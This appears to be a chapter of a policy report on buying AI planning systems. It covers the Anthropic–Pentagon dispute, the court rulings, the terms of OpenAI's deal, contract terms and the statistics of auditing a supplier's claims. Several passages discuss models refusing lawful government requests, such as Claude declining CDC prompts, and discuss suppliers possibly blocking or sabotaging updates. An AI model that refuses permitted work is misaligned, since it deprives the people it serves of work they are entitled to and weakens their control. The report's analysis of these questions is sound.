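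*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Maven during the Iran campaign. Like the minister with her three depot sites, a commander who approves a target from such a list doesn't see what the software left out. It is unclear how often commanders rejected or reordered Claude's proposals, so the *Post* report is good evidence that the model contributed to targeting but is little help in judging how much it decided.

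Two contracts set the terms for Claude in Maven, one between the Pentagon and Palantir and the other between Palantir and Anthropic. Companies that offered Claude to the military on their own platforms had to accept Anthropic's usage policy, so a contract between two companies limited what a commander could do. Tillipman warns that in such a chain, the developer's direct agreement with the government may not fully determine how the military uses the model.

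### The "any lawful use" memo

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the Pentagon's demand general policy. In a strategy memo, he required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this second instruction could cover safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms. If so, a supplier could sign the required clause and still break the policy by delivering a model that refuses a lawful request.

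Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two prohibitions. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. A better model could resolve the reliability objection, but resolving the surveillance objection would require a new law. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted by WFMD, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who would decide future cases.

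On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat the company as a danger to national security. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security, to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no statutory basis.

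The paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the latest draft contract and said he thought they were "very close here".

Civilian agencies may get a similar rule. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted a clause that Tillipman says would prohibit AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". The government has some reason to want this, since an agency that plans for epidemics needs a model that will answer questions about them. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of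 the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

Suppliers and buyers may disagree about which refusals are "discretionary". If a hospital model refuses to forecast bed demand because its admissions data are three weeks old, the supplier may call that a technical limit while the hospital calls it a policy. A clause that banned both kinds of refusal would remove a useful warning. A buyer could avoid this by requiring the supplier to list each case in which the model refuses and why, and by approving the list before delivery.

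### Two courts and two statutes

Anthropic has won one case and lost another because the Pentagon designated it under two laws. Section 3252 of the US military code concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, or FASCSA, covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product.

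In March the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and the president's order, and on 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. According to her order, once the Pentagon was using a version of Claude, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see the prompts. Claude Gov's monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them and the tool could not intervene. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before approving. The prohibitions on surveillance and autonomous warfare were promises that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

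Michael told the court in March that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he had dropped that claim, and the government came to argue instead that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin found no evidence that it would, and concluded that the government had punished the company for its public criticism. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from another supplier.

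The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears challenges under FASCSA, declined in April to suspend that designation. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority treated training Claude to decline certain tasks as "manipulating" it. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably meant well, but wrote that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). It also found that the Pentagon had acted because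 Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had by then abandoned the claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The majority instead relied on Anthropic's power over later versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's remark that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "that remain trapped in amber".

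The majority has a point, since a ministry that can keep its current version forever will still want a better one. But the Pentagon could already protect itself by running the same tasks through the old and new versions. It would probably notice if the new one had begun to refuse some of them, and it could then keep the old one. Such tests are much less likely to expose deliberate sabotage, but Lin pointed out that many other defence software suppliers could also slip unwanted functions into an update. A right to reject updates would have dealt with most of the risk particular to Anthropic.

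The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. The National Law Review suggests that the government could now designate a software company merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the full court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks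 it will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own work and from work its contractors do for it, but Lin's injunction still blocks the other designation and the wider ban.

### How hard it was to remove Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The *Washington Post* report that Tillipman cites said that, at about the same time, commanders depended so heavily on Claude that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* gives 30 September as the department's deadline for ending all work with Anthropic.

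Accounts of the removal's progress differ. Vincent reported in September that the classified part was nearly finished. Toh and Mullins wrote in late October that the military was still struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems, but the articles they link to on this point are from March, so Vincent's report is better evidence of how far the removal had got. Toh and Mullins also doubt that the replacements are adequate. Completing the removal would not show whether they are, so the Pentagon would have to compare how well the old and new models did the same planning tasks.

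About six months after the removal order, the Pentagon was still moving classified work off Claude, even though it already had rival developers under contract. A smaller ministry would have fewer systems to change, but it would probably also have fewer engineers and no second supplier.

Contractors have had to work out what the ban covers. It applies to products used "as part of the performance of the contract", and the National Law Review asks whether that includes an accounting tool that uses Claude. Mondaq says contractors have no duty to remove anything until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Some may drop Claude altogether because that is simpler than finding out which of their tools support Pentagon work.

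### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon a few hours after Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "rushed", and OpenAI published amendments on 2 March after a public backlash. It has disclosed only parts of the text. The table compares what is public about each company's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
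| General rule | Most restrictions dropped, two kept | Any lawful use |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Whatever existing law and Pentagon policy allow |
| Intelligence work | Analysis of foreign intelligence allowed | No use by Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |
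| Who interprets the limits | Anthropic wanted to keep the power to enforce them | The Pentagon, at least at first |
| Technical control | None once the model is deployed | OpenAI runs the model in the cloud with its own safety filters |

The surveillance clauses could apply differently to the same case. Suppose planners use a model and location data from a million phones to predict which roads evacuees will take, and the output also shows where particular people sleep. Tillipman points out that OpenAI's clause might not cover this by-product, because it includes the word "intentionally" and nobody set out to monitor anyone. Anthropic's clause would not depend on intent, but the parties could still argue about whether a by-product is "surveillance" and how many people make it "mass". Either clause would work better if it specified what staff must do with personal information revealed by accident.

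The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the prohibition or limit it to surveillance that the law already forbids. Tillipman finds the second reading more likely, and it would leave the Pentagon to interpret its own restriction. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". That wording would be most useful for the policy on autonomous weapons, since the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies without asking Congress. But outsiders can't tell from the published extracts whether the Pentagon would still have to follow the current policy after rewriting it.

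OpenAI has more technical control over its system than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. OpenAI says it controls access to the model, can update the filters that check how people use it, and has security-cleared staff involved. It is unclear whether the contract would require OpenAI to remove a block if those filters stopped a lawful request. The government originally feared that a supplier would interfere during an operation, so that fear applies more to OpenAI's cloud service than it did to Claude Gov. Altman has told employees that they don't get to make operational decisions. That may reassure the Pentagon, but a commander would be safer with a clause that specifies when OpenAI may block a request.

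Google followed with an agreement on classified work, which the *Guardian* reported in April 2026. Toh and Mullins include it among deals that appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models. That would put Google closer to OpenAI than to Anthropic on permitted uses. It doesn't show whether Google can filter requests or withdraw the service.

### Who should make the rules

Tillipman argues that these contracts cannot replace public law. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and the public has no say in its terms. The supplier also can't easily enforce it. Under the standard procurement rules, a supplier that thinks the government has broken the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. Many of these deals seem to be "other transaction" agreements, which the law behind that process doesn't cover, so the parties have only the dispute procedure they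 negotiated. The supplier might have a right to terminate, but by the time it does, the disputed use has already happened. Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide such questions.

Defenders of the Pentagon can reply that elected governments, not companies, are accountable for wars. Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, compares Anthropic's position to Lockheed Martin selling the military a fighter jet and then choosing its missions. He also puts to readers who sympathise with Anthropic that a later president should be able to drop a supplier, say xAI, that refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement.

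This is a good argument for changing suppliers. Anthropic did not dispute the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another company. There is little evidence that Anthropic interfered with operations. One of its executives reportedly asked Palantir about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection, and there is no record of it trying to stop the use. Michael's account is more worrying. He said Anthropic wanted officials to call in real time for an exception to either prohibition. If he is right, a company would have been deciding individual cases during operations. A fixed prohibition is much easier for commanders to plan around, because they know about it in advance and can have another model ready.

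But if suppliers have no say, the Pentagon alone interprets its own limits. Rozenshtein notes that surveillance law predates machines that can monitor millions of people at once, so "lawful" covers more than it used to. The Pentagon's handling of the designation also suggests that it needs outside supervision. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote one while he was negotiating the contract. Section 3252 required Hegseth to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his six letters discussed none. A judge did not rule on these failings until six months later. These cases did not test whether the Pentagon misreads surveillance law.

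Rozenshtein wants Congress to decide which AI systems the military may buy and what companies must or must not build into them. He argues that only legislation would survive a change of supplier or president. If Anthropic refuses a use, the Pentagon can find a company that allows it, as it largely did within hours. But the dispute also shows how legislation can fall short. Congress had required the explanation that Hegseth's letters left out, but didn't ask for it when the letters arrived. Judges reached opposite results partly because two statutes used slightly different verbs. A law on military AI would need precise definitions and committees that follow up. Tillipman and Rozenshtein are right that the main limits should come from legislation, but a ministry that must buy a system this year can't wait for it.

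### When supply stops for other reasons

The clearest interruptions for government users in 2026 came from the president's order. Within days the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the General Services Administration suspended it on a service that other agencies used. The health department announced that it would disable Claude, and told staff on 2 March to work out what depended on it. The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. These agencies were not themselves in dispute with Anthropic over surveillance or weapons, and a court later found the ban unlawful. An exit plan that covered only the supplier's failures would not have prepared them for the order.

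Suppliers can also choose to leave, as Google did with Project Maven, or stop work for safety reasons. Some AI developers paused work in 2026 because of safety concerns, and it is unclear whether this cut off any government user. A pause in training new models delays the buyer's next version. If the developer stops running an existing model, buyers with a cloud-only service lose it immediately, but those whose copy runs outside the developer's control, as Claude Gov does, can keep using it.

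Continuing to use the model may be unwise if the developer has found a dangerous fault. The ministry needs to know what the developer found before it can compare the risk of using the model with the risk of planning without it.

The notice period matters most when there is no such copy. If the depot ministry needs nine months to rebuild and test its application on another model, and the supplier can withdraw with three months' notice, the ministry would be without the system for six months. It can avoid or prepare for this gap by negotiating longer notice, keeping a second model ready or training staff to plan by hand. Toh and Mullins would go further and have the government maintain key parts itself, particularly the data systems, although they accept that this would cost more at first.

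### Terms to settle before signing

Six terms would cover most of these powers:

1. The contract should list permitted and prohibited uses, define words such as "autonomous" and "mass", and apply the definitions to a few difficult cases. Every company in the chain should accept the same list, and the ministry should see the terms between the integrator and the model's developer.
2. A named official should decide whether a disputed use is allowed and record the reasons. Somebody outside the buying office should review the decision within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days.
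3. The contract should say what happens before that review. The better default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A supply operation already under way should usually continue, whereas a new search through citizens' records should wait.
4. The supplier should disclose known changes in what each new version will refuse. The ministry should be able to reject the version after running its own tasks on it, and keep the old one for at least as long as it would take to replace the supplier.
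5. The contract should state whether the supplier can block individual requests or suspend the whole service, on what grounds, and with how much notice. It should require the supplier to report serious safety findings promptly, even if it doesn't intend to suspend anything.
6. The parties should name a court or arbitrator and a timetable for disputes, especially in an other transaction agreement. The supplier should promise help with a move to another system at a price fixed in advance, including when the government itself orders the move.

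A developer may reasonably refuse to let a copy of its model run outside its control, because someone could steal it. The ministry could ask to run the model at a cloud company that both sides trust and that follows the contract's rules on suspension. If the developer rejects that too, the ministry can still buy the developer's cloud service for work it could do without for nine months, such as comparing sites for a future depot. It can use a system it controls to supply forces already in the field.

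## Testing the supplier's claims and auditing the system

A ministry with the right to reject a new version of the siting model still has to find out whether that version works well. The supplier will probably have demonstrated it on cases it handles well, so the ministry has to test it on others or pay someone independent to do so.

### A test in seven steps

Suppose the supplier says its model "finds better depot sites". An auditor could test the claim in this order:

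1. State the claim so that it could turn out to be false. "Better" might become "in more than 99 cases out of 100, the top-ranked site keeps units supplied for the first 30 days of a crisis". Officials should agree on what counts as a failure before they see any results.
2. Obtain the data and records, including the inputs, the configuration file, the version number, the log of rejected sites and a note of every change that staff made by hand.
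3. Rebuild a baseline, which is the result the ministry would have got without the product.
4. Test the model on past cases, giving it only the data that planners had at the time.
5. Vary the settings to find out when the ranking changes.
6. Test rare conditions, such as a closed port, a doubling of fuel prices or a day of false reports.
7. Repeat the tests after each update.

A fair baseline tests the old method under the same conditions as the supplier's model. If the model runs on newly cleaned data and the ministry's old spreadsheet doesn't, the comparison may only measure the benefit of the cleaning. The Navy's published results from its submarine pilot compare the hours planners spent, not the quality of their schedules. The disputed benefits of the NHS platform depend partly on what hospitals would have achieved without it.

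Another limitation of past cases is that they show only the results of the option chosen. If the ministry built a depot at Site A in 2015, nobody knows how Site B would have performed, but the auditor can still check forecasts for Site A, such as the predicted days of shortage. Suppose the auditor has 40 such cases. The supplier's model and the spreadsheet are both accurate enough in 27 and both wrong in 2. Only the model is right in 7, and only the spreadsheet in 4. The model is therefore right in 34 cases and the spreadsheet in 31, but if the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 4 more than half the time. If the supplier's model is a language model, its training data may include accounts of how a past crisis ended, so unpublished exercises or events after the training date are safer test material.

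In the depot model, the ranking flipped when the price of a day's shortage passed £5m, so the auditor should try values on both sides of that figure and ask for the near-optimal alternatives too. The auditor should also check whether, under rare conditions, the software warns staff that data are missing or displays a confident ranking anyway. Some test cases should stay secret so that the developer can't tune the next update to them. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes something similar for urban-planning tools, with public bodies turning residents' concerns into tests and rerunning them on later releases to see whether an old problem has returned.

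### Why rare crises supply too few cases

Say the ministry wants to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more. If the true rate were exactly 1%, the model would pass a single case with probability 0.99, and *n* independent cases in a row with probability 0.99 to the power *n*. After 100 cases that probability is still 37%, so a model that fails too often could easily have got through. To find where it falls to 5%, solve

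0.99^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The auditor needs 299 test cases without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the test allows one failure, the auditor needs about 473 cases.

| Independent cases, all passed | Failure rates ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% or more |
| 20 | 14% or more |
| 60 | 5% or more |
| 300 | 1% or more |
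| 3,000 | 0.1% or more |

A country that has one serious supply crisis every ten years would need 3,000 years to record 300 of them. If the model handled all five past crises well, the ministry still could not rule out a failure rate of 40%.

Counting every output as a separate case overstates the evidence. According to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign. Those targets came from one model in one war, and many probably relied on the same intelligence, so one bad source could have made hundreds of them wrong. Even a perfect record would be little evidence of how the system would perform against a different enemy. Likewise, testing a grid operator's system on 300 hours of a single winter storm isn't equivalent to testing it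 on 300 storms, and running one case through a language model 300 times only measures how much its answers vary.

Simulation can supply the numbers, but every run shares the simulator's assumptions. If the simulator wrongly assumes that railways keep running in wartime, 300 simulated crises will all contain that mistake. An auditor could honestly report "no failures in 300 simulated crises, assuming working railways", and the minister would know which assumption to question.

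### The 2012 rail franchise

Even a conventional model can contain errors that simple arithmetic would reveal. In August 2012 Britain's Department for Transport announced that FirstGroup had beaten Virgin to run trains on the West Coast Main Line for at least 13 years. Seven weeks later the department cancelled the competition because its calculations were wrong.

The bidders had promised the government payments that rose over the life of the franchise. A company that promised too much might abandon the franchise if revenue fell short, so the department required its parent company to agree to lend it money if needed, with larger loans for riskier bids. Officials calculated the loans with a model that the department had developed for a different purpose. The model gave results in constant prices, but officials treated them as cash amounts. At 3% inflation, a £100m shortfall in constant prices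 is £134m in cash after ten years, so the loans were too small. Officials then departed from the model's figures when they asked FirstGroup for £200m and Virgin for £40m. An inquiry led by the businessman Sam Laidlaw found that the guidance to bidders did not allow for this discretion.

The department hadn't given the model to the bidders, so they couldn't check its calculations. The errors emerged after Virgin went to court and officials had to prepare a defence. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee put the cost to taxpayers at £50m or more.

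The department controlled this model and could have inspected every formula, so lack of access doesn't explain why it missed the error. An official who had calculated one loan by hand would probably have noticed that inflation was missing. Virgin, as the losing bidder, had the strongest reason to look for mistakes. When a contract is awarded directly, without competition, there is no losing bidder to do this.

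The government responded by reviewing its other models. Sir Nicholas Macpherson, then the Treasury's most senior official, reported in March 2013 that departments had about 500 business-critical models, whose failure could cause serious financial, legal or reputational damage. He recommended that departments publish lists of these models and assign each one a single senior official, who would be responsible for it and confirm that it was fit for purpose before it was used. The Treasury's *Aqua Book* (2015), which gives analysts guidance on quality, distinguishes verification, which checks that a model does what its builders intended, from validation, which checks that it suits the question. Under this guidance, officials would have had to ask whether a model built for another purpose could be used to set the size of a loan.

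Nine years after Macpherson's report, the National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) found that departments had made progress but followed the guidance unevenly. Some had not published up-to-date lists, and officials often planned around a single forecast without properly examining how wrong it could be.

Parliament would at least learn from a published list that the depot model exists and who is responsible for it. But that official can't honestly confirm that a product is fit for purpose if the supplier won't disclose how it works, and Macpherson's reforms gave officials no new power to obtain that information.

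### What outsiders have managed to see

Four recent studies show how much buyers and researchers can learn about a supplier's system with different degrees of access. They cover city services, education and job placement rather than strategic planning, so they provide evidence about access to purchased software but don't show how well planning models work.

Some AI systems are never reviewed. Nari Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. Staff described AI that arrived outside a formal tender, for example through small purchases, free trials or updates to software the city already had. A city that asks its questions about AI only in formal tenders won't ask them about these products. Interviews with 19 people can't show how common this is nationally, but they reveal a gap that stricter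 tenders wouldn't close.

Suppliers' answers to governments' questions often lack the facts an auditor needs. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments send to AI suppliers. They scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 people, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies. Sixteen forms earned the top score for explaining the product's purpose. Twenty-two earned the lowest score on training data, and 22 did on evaluation. Twenty-one reported no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" but did not describe the test.

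The interviews help explain these omissions. Suppliers feared that competitors would obtain their answers through public-records requests, and one said of its methods, "that's our edge". Others had built their products on another company's foundation model and didn't have the information themselves. Some customers weren't looking for it. One, a city finance specialist, said the programming didn't matter, only whether the product solved the problem. Low scores don't prove that the products were untested, since a supplier may keep good results private. But most of these forms didn't contain enough information for a ministry to carry out even the first three steps of the test above. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the forms to start a conversation and adding pilots, system tests or independent audits.

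A buyer that receives only the software's scores can try to correct them afterwards. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of doing this, using the case of an Ontario college whose software predicts which new students will finish their course so that advisers can contact the rest. The researchers couldn't experiment on the operational system, so they built a replica from 168,550 student records and adjusted only its output.

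The replica rated 92% of international students as likely to succeed, compared with 76% of domestic students. Two of the corrections widened this gap because they treated the smaller group, in this case international students, as the disadvantaged one. One raised the international figure to 96%. Among international students who went on to fail or leave, the share rated as likely to succeed rose from 56% to 77%, and advisers would not have known to contact them. Another correction made the ratings nearly equal across groups by flagging about half of all students, far more than the advisers could see.

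These exact figures come from the replica, and the supplier's product might behave differently. But it is generally hard to correct a score without knowing its cause. A ministry that saw only the depot scores could add ten points to every northern site, but it still wouldn't know whether the port had scored badly because of its cost, an old survey or a typing error.

Auditors had the fullest access in Barcelona. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) reports how her firm, Eticas, audited the city's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa. The agency's staff search a commercial platform called TalentClue for candidates and send employers a shortlist. The auditors analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from 2017 to 2022, and followed them through seven stages, from the employer's request to the final choice.

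Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The stages in between looked less equal. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, staff shortlisted 7.4% of women and 9.5% of men. For full-time jobs, the figures were 9.0% and 11.9%. People aged 55 or over made up 15.6% of the city's workforce but didn't appear in the data, perhaps because they never registered or because somebody had removed their records.

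The auditors couldn't establish what caused these differences. TalentClue's owner withheld its matching and ranking method from both the agency and the auditors, so the auditors couldn't explain the rankings even with five years of operational records. Staff hadn't recorded their search terms, and nobody had recorded which candidates the platform left out. The depot ministry has the same problem with the northern port. It could solve much of it by logging rejected sites, which doesn't require access to source code.

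The shortlisting gap also shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining of the software. The pool of candidates or the habits of staff may have changed. Repeating the tests only after updates would miss such changes, so a ministry should also repeat them at fixed intervals. The audit's funding terms restricted it to bias and fairness, and Galdón-Clavell notes that this limited what it could find. Whoever pays for an audit of the depot model should not be able to exclude the ranking from it.

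### What contracts, standards and public registers reveal

Officials can choose from several ready-made tools, which differ in how much they would reveal about the missing port.

| Tool | Could it explain why the port disappeared? | How well is it followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Audit clause | Yes, if it covers settings, versions and rejected options | Depends on the supplier's cooperation and the buyer's skill |
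| EU model clauses | Probably, if the buyer adopts the full version and specifies the logs | Voluntary, with use unclear |
| IEEE 3119-2025 | Only by prompting the buyer to ask | Voluntary and still new |
| UK transparency records | No, but they can show that a system exists | Required of central government, slow to start |
| US AI inventories | No, but they can list the use and its purpose | Incomplete, with defence largely exempt |

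An audit clause gives the deepest access, but only when somebody uses it. McConvey and colleagues point to earlier research in which technical complexity and uncooperative suppliers made such rights useless. A ministry could test its audit right with little effort by asking the supplier, within a month of signing, to reproduce one past ranking from the stored inputs, settings and model version. If the supplier can't, the ministry will learn this before it depends on the system.

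A buyer can use the EU model clauses instead of drafting its own. A network of European public buyers revised them in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The full version covers technical documentation, logs, human oversight, explanations of results and audits. It leaves payment and liability to the main contract, which can weaken these requirements. If the main contract sets no penalty for refusing an audit, the supplier has little reason to cooperate.

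IEEE 3119-2025, a procurement standard from the international engineering association, guides officials through defining the problem, evaluating suppliers and products, and negotiating and monitoring the contract. It suits an agency that has never bought AI before. It gives no one the right to access a supplier's system, and because it is so recent, there is little evidence yet on whether buyers who follow it get better products.

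Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard sets out what public bodies should publish about each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public, including its supplier, purpose, data and human oversight. The government made it mandatory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 departments had published 33 records. The Public Accounts Committee criticised that number, which has since grown. Exemptions cover national security, so the depot model would probably never appear. Citizens might learn from a record that a hospital forecasting tool exists, but not how it weighs the risk of empty beds against the risk of a shortage.

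American agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 GAO found that 15 of the 20 agencies with inventories had supplied incomplete or inaccurate data. The Defense Department doesn't have to list its individual uses. An inventory also relies on the agency's own classifications, so it would have repeated the Department of Veterans Affairs' mistake about its chat tool.

Compulsory audits can disappoint too. New York City's law on hiring software requires annual checks for bias, but researchers cited by Galdón-Clavell found that only 5% of the 391 employers they examined had posted an audit report. Of the posted audits, 96% reported passing ratios. Some employers may have decided that the law didn't apply to them, and those with poor results had a reason not to publish.

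### Planning systems and the EU AI Act

The AI Act goes further than a register by imposing legal duties on suppliers and users. Its strictest ordinary rules apply to systems used for purposes on a "high-risk" list, and many planning systems are used for purposes that are not on it.

| System | Probable status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Software that ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| A safety component in the operation of an electricity network | High-risk |
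| A model that recommends which power lines to build | Probably not high-risk |
| Software that prioritises emergency patients | High-risk |
| A forecast of how many beds a hospital will need | Probably not high-risk |
| A model that divides government borrowing between short and long bonds | Not high-risk |
| Software used exclusively for military planning | Outside the Act |

The list concentrates on physical safety and decisions about individuals. It covers a programme that rejects one person's benefit claim but probably not one that divides a million vaccine doses among regions, although the second could affect far more people.

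Under the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document it, build in automatic logs, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 72 requires a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Galdón-Clavell points out that the customer holds much of the necessary data, as it did in Barcelona, so the contract has to specify who shares which data. An amendment agreed in May 2026 delayed the deadline for such systems to 2 December 2027.

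The exclusion for defence and national security depends on the system's purpose, whatever kind of company is involved. If the depot supplier sold the same software to a civilian relief agency, the Act would apply to that use, though the software would be high-risk only if the use was on the Act's list. A defence ministry can still copy the Act's duties into its contract for an excluded system, using the full EU model clauses as a starting text.

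### Waiving tests to gain speed

The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, has moved in the opposite direction. Hegseth's memo of January 2026, which introduced the "any lawful use" clause, lists test and evaluation, certification, contracting and "authorizations to operate" among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate (Department of War, 2026). An authorization to operate is the approval that software needs before it can run on a military network.

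A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. Hegseth told an audience at SpaceX that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Officials must get the newest AI models to users within 30 days of public release and make this "a primary procurement criterion". They must also measure how quickly projects deploy AI and how much staff use it. The policy covers planning software, since one of its seven priority projects is for AI agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

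The approval process does waste time. According to Defense One, an official of the Defense Innovation Unit told a defence forum in 2025 that getting an authorization to operate was "a tremendous barrier" in time and cost, though she thought its intent was good. *Outpaced*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, finds that reforms have barely changed the first half of the process, where new commercial suppliers lose the most time. Offices are supposed to reuse one another's approvals, but this has worked less well than intended. Delay also protects existing suppliers. Britain's defence ministry, for example, gave reaccreditation as one of its reasons for not replacing Palantir.

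Among supporters, a Hudson Institute article blames thousands of internal rules that no law requires, and welcomes a board that can remove obstacles rather than only study them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that China is adopting AI faster and argues that critics overlook the Pentagon's existing rules on human oversight and accountability. Hegseth's memo is blunter, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be right for a tool that sorts spare-parts requests, where staff notice an error within days, but it is much harder to defend for a ranking of depots that the army will use for 20 years.

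Critics object mainly that nothing replaces the waived checks. Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the memo doesn't mention compensating controls, substitute safeguards such as restricting a system's use until somebody has tested it. The article *Governance as a “Blocker”* adds that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the procurement workforce just as the memo calls for more judgement from it. In May 2025 Hegseth had also ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size.

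The 30-day target makes the shortage worse. In May 2026 the department increased the number of AI companies authorised for its most secret networks from one to eight, according to War on the Rocks. If each company released four models a year, evaluators would have to assess 32 models a year, each within a month, and repeat the work for each important use. War on the Rocks accepts that the old barriers should have been removed sooner, but argues that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate models that keep changing. It also reports that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the priority projects, which suggests that approvals weren't the only cause of delay.

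The Army launched Project Gatekeeper in October 2026 to accredit suppliers' software faster, and Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that advanced AI models would soon help with its security tests. Automation could speed up accreditation without removing these tests. But a model that recommends depots could pass them and still recommend a bad depot, so the Army would need to test its recommendations separately.

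Parts of Hegseth's memo could help an auditor. It requires suppliers of AI systems to document their interfaces well enough for another company to connect its software without the main contractor's help. It also gives officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the Pentagon's AI office. A testing team with those powers could obtain input data and run a rival model alongside the supplier's.

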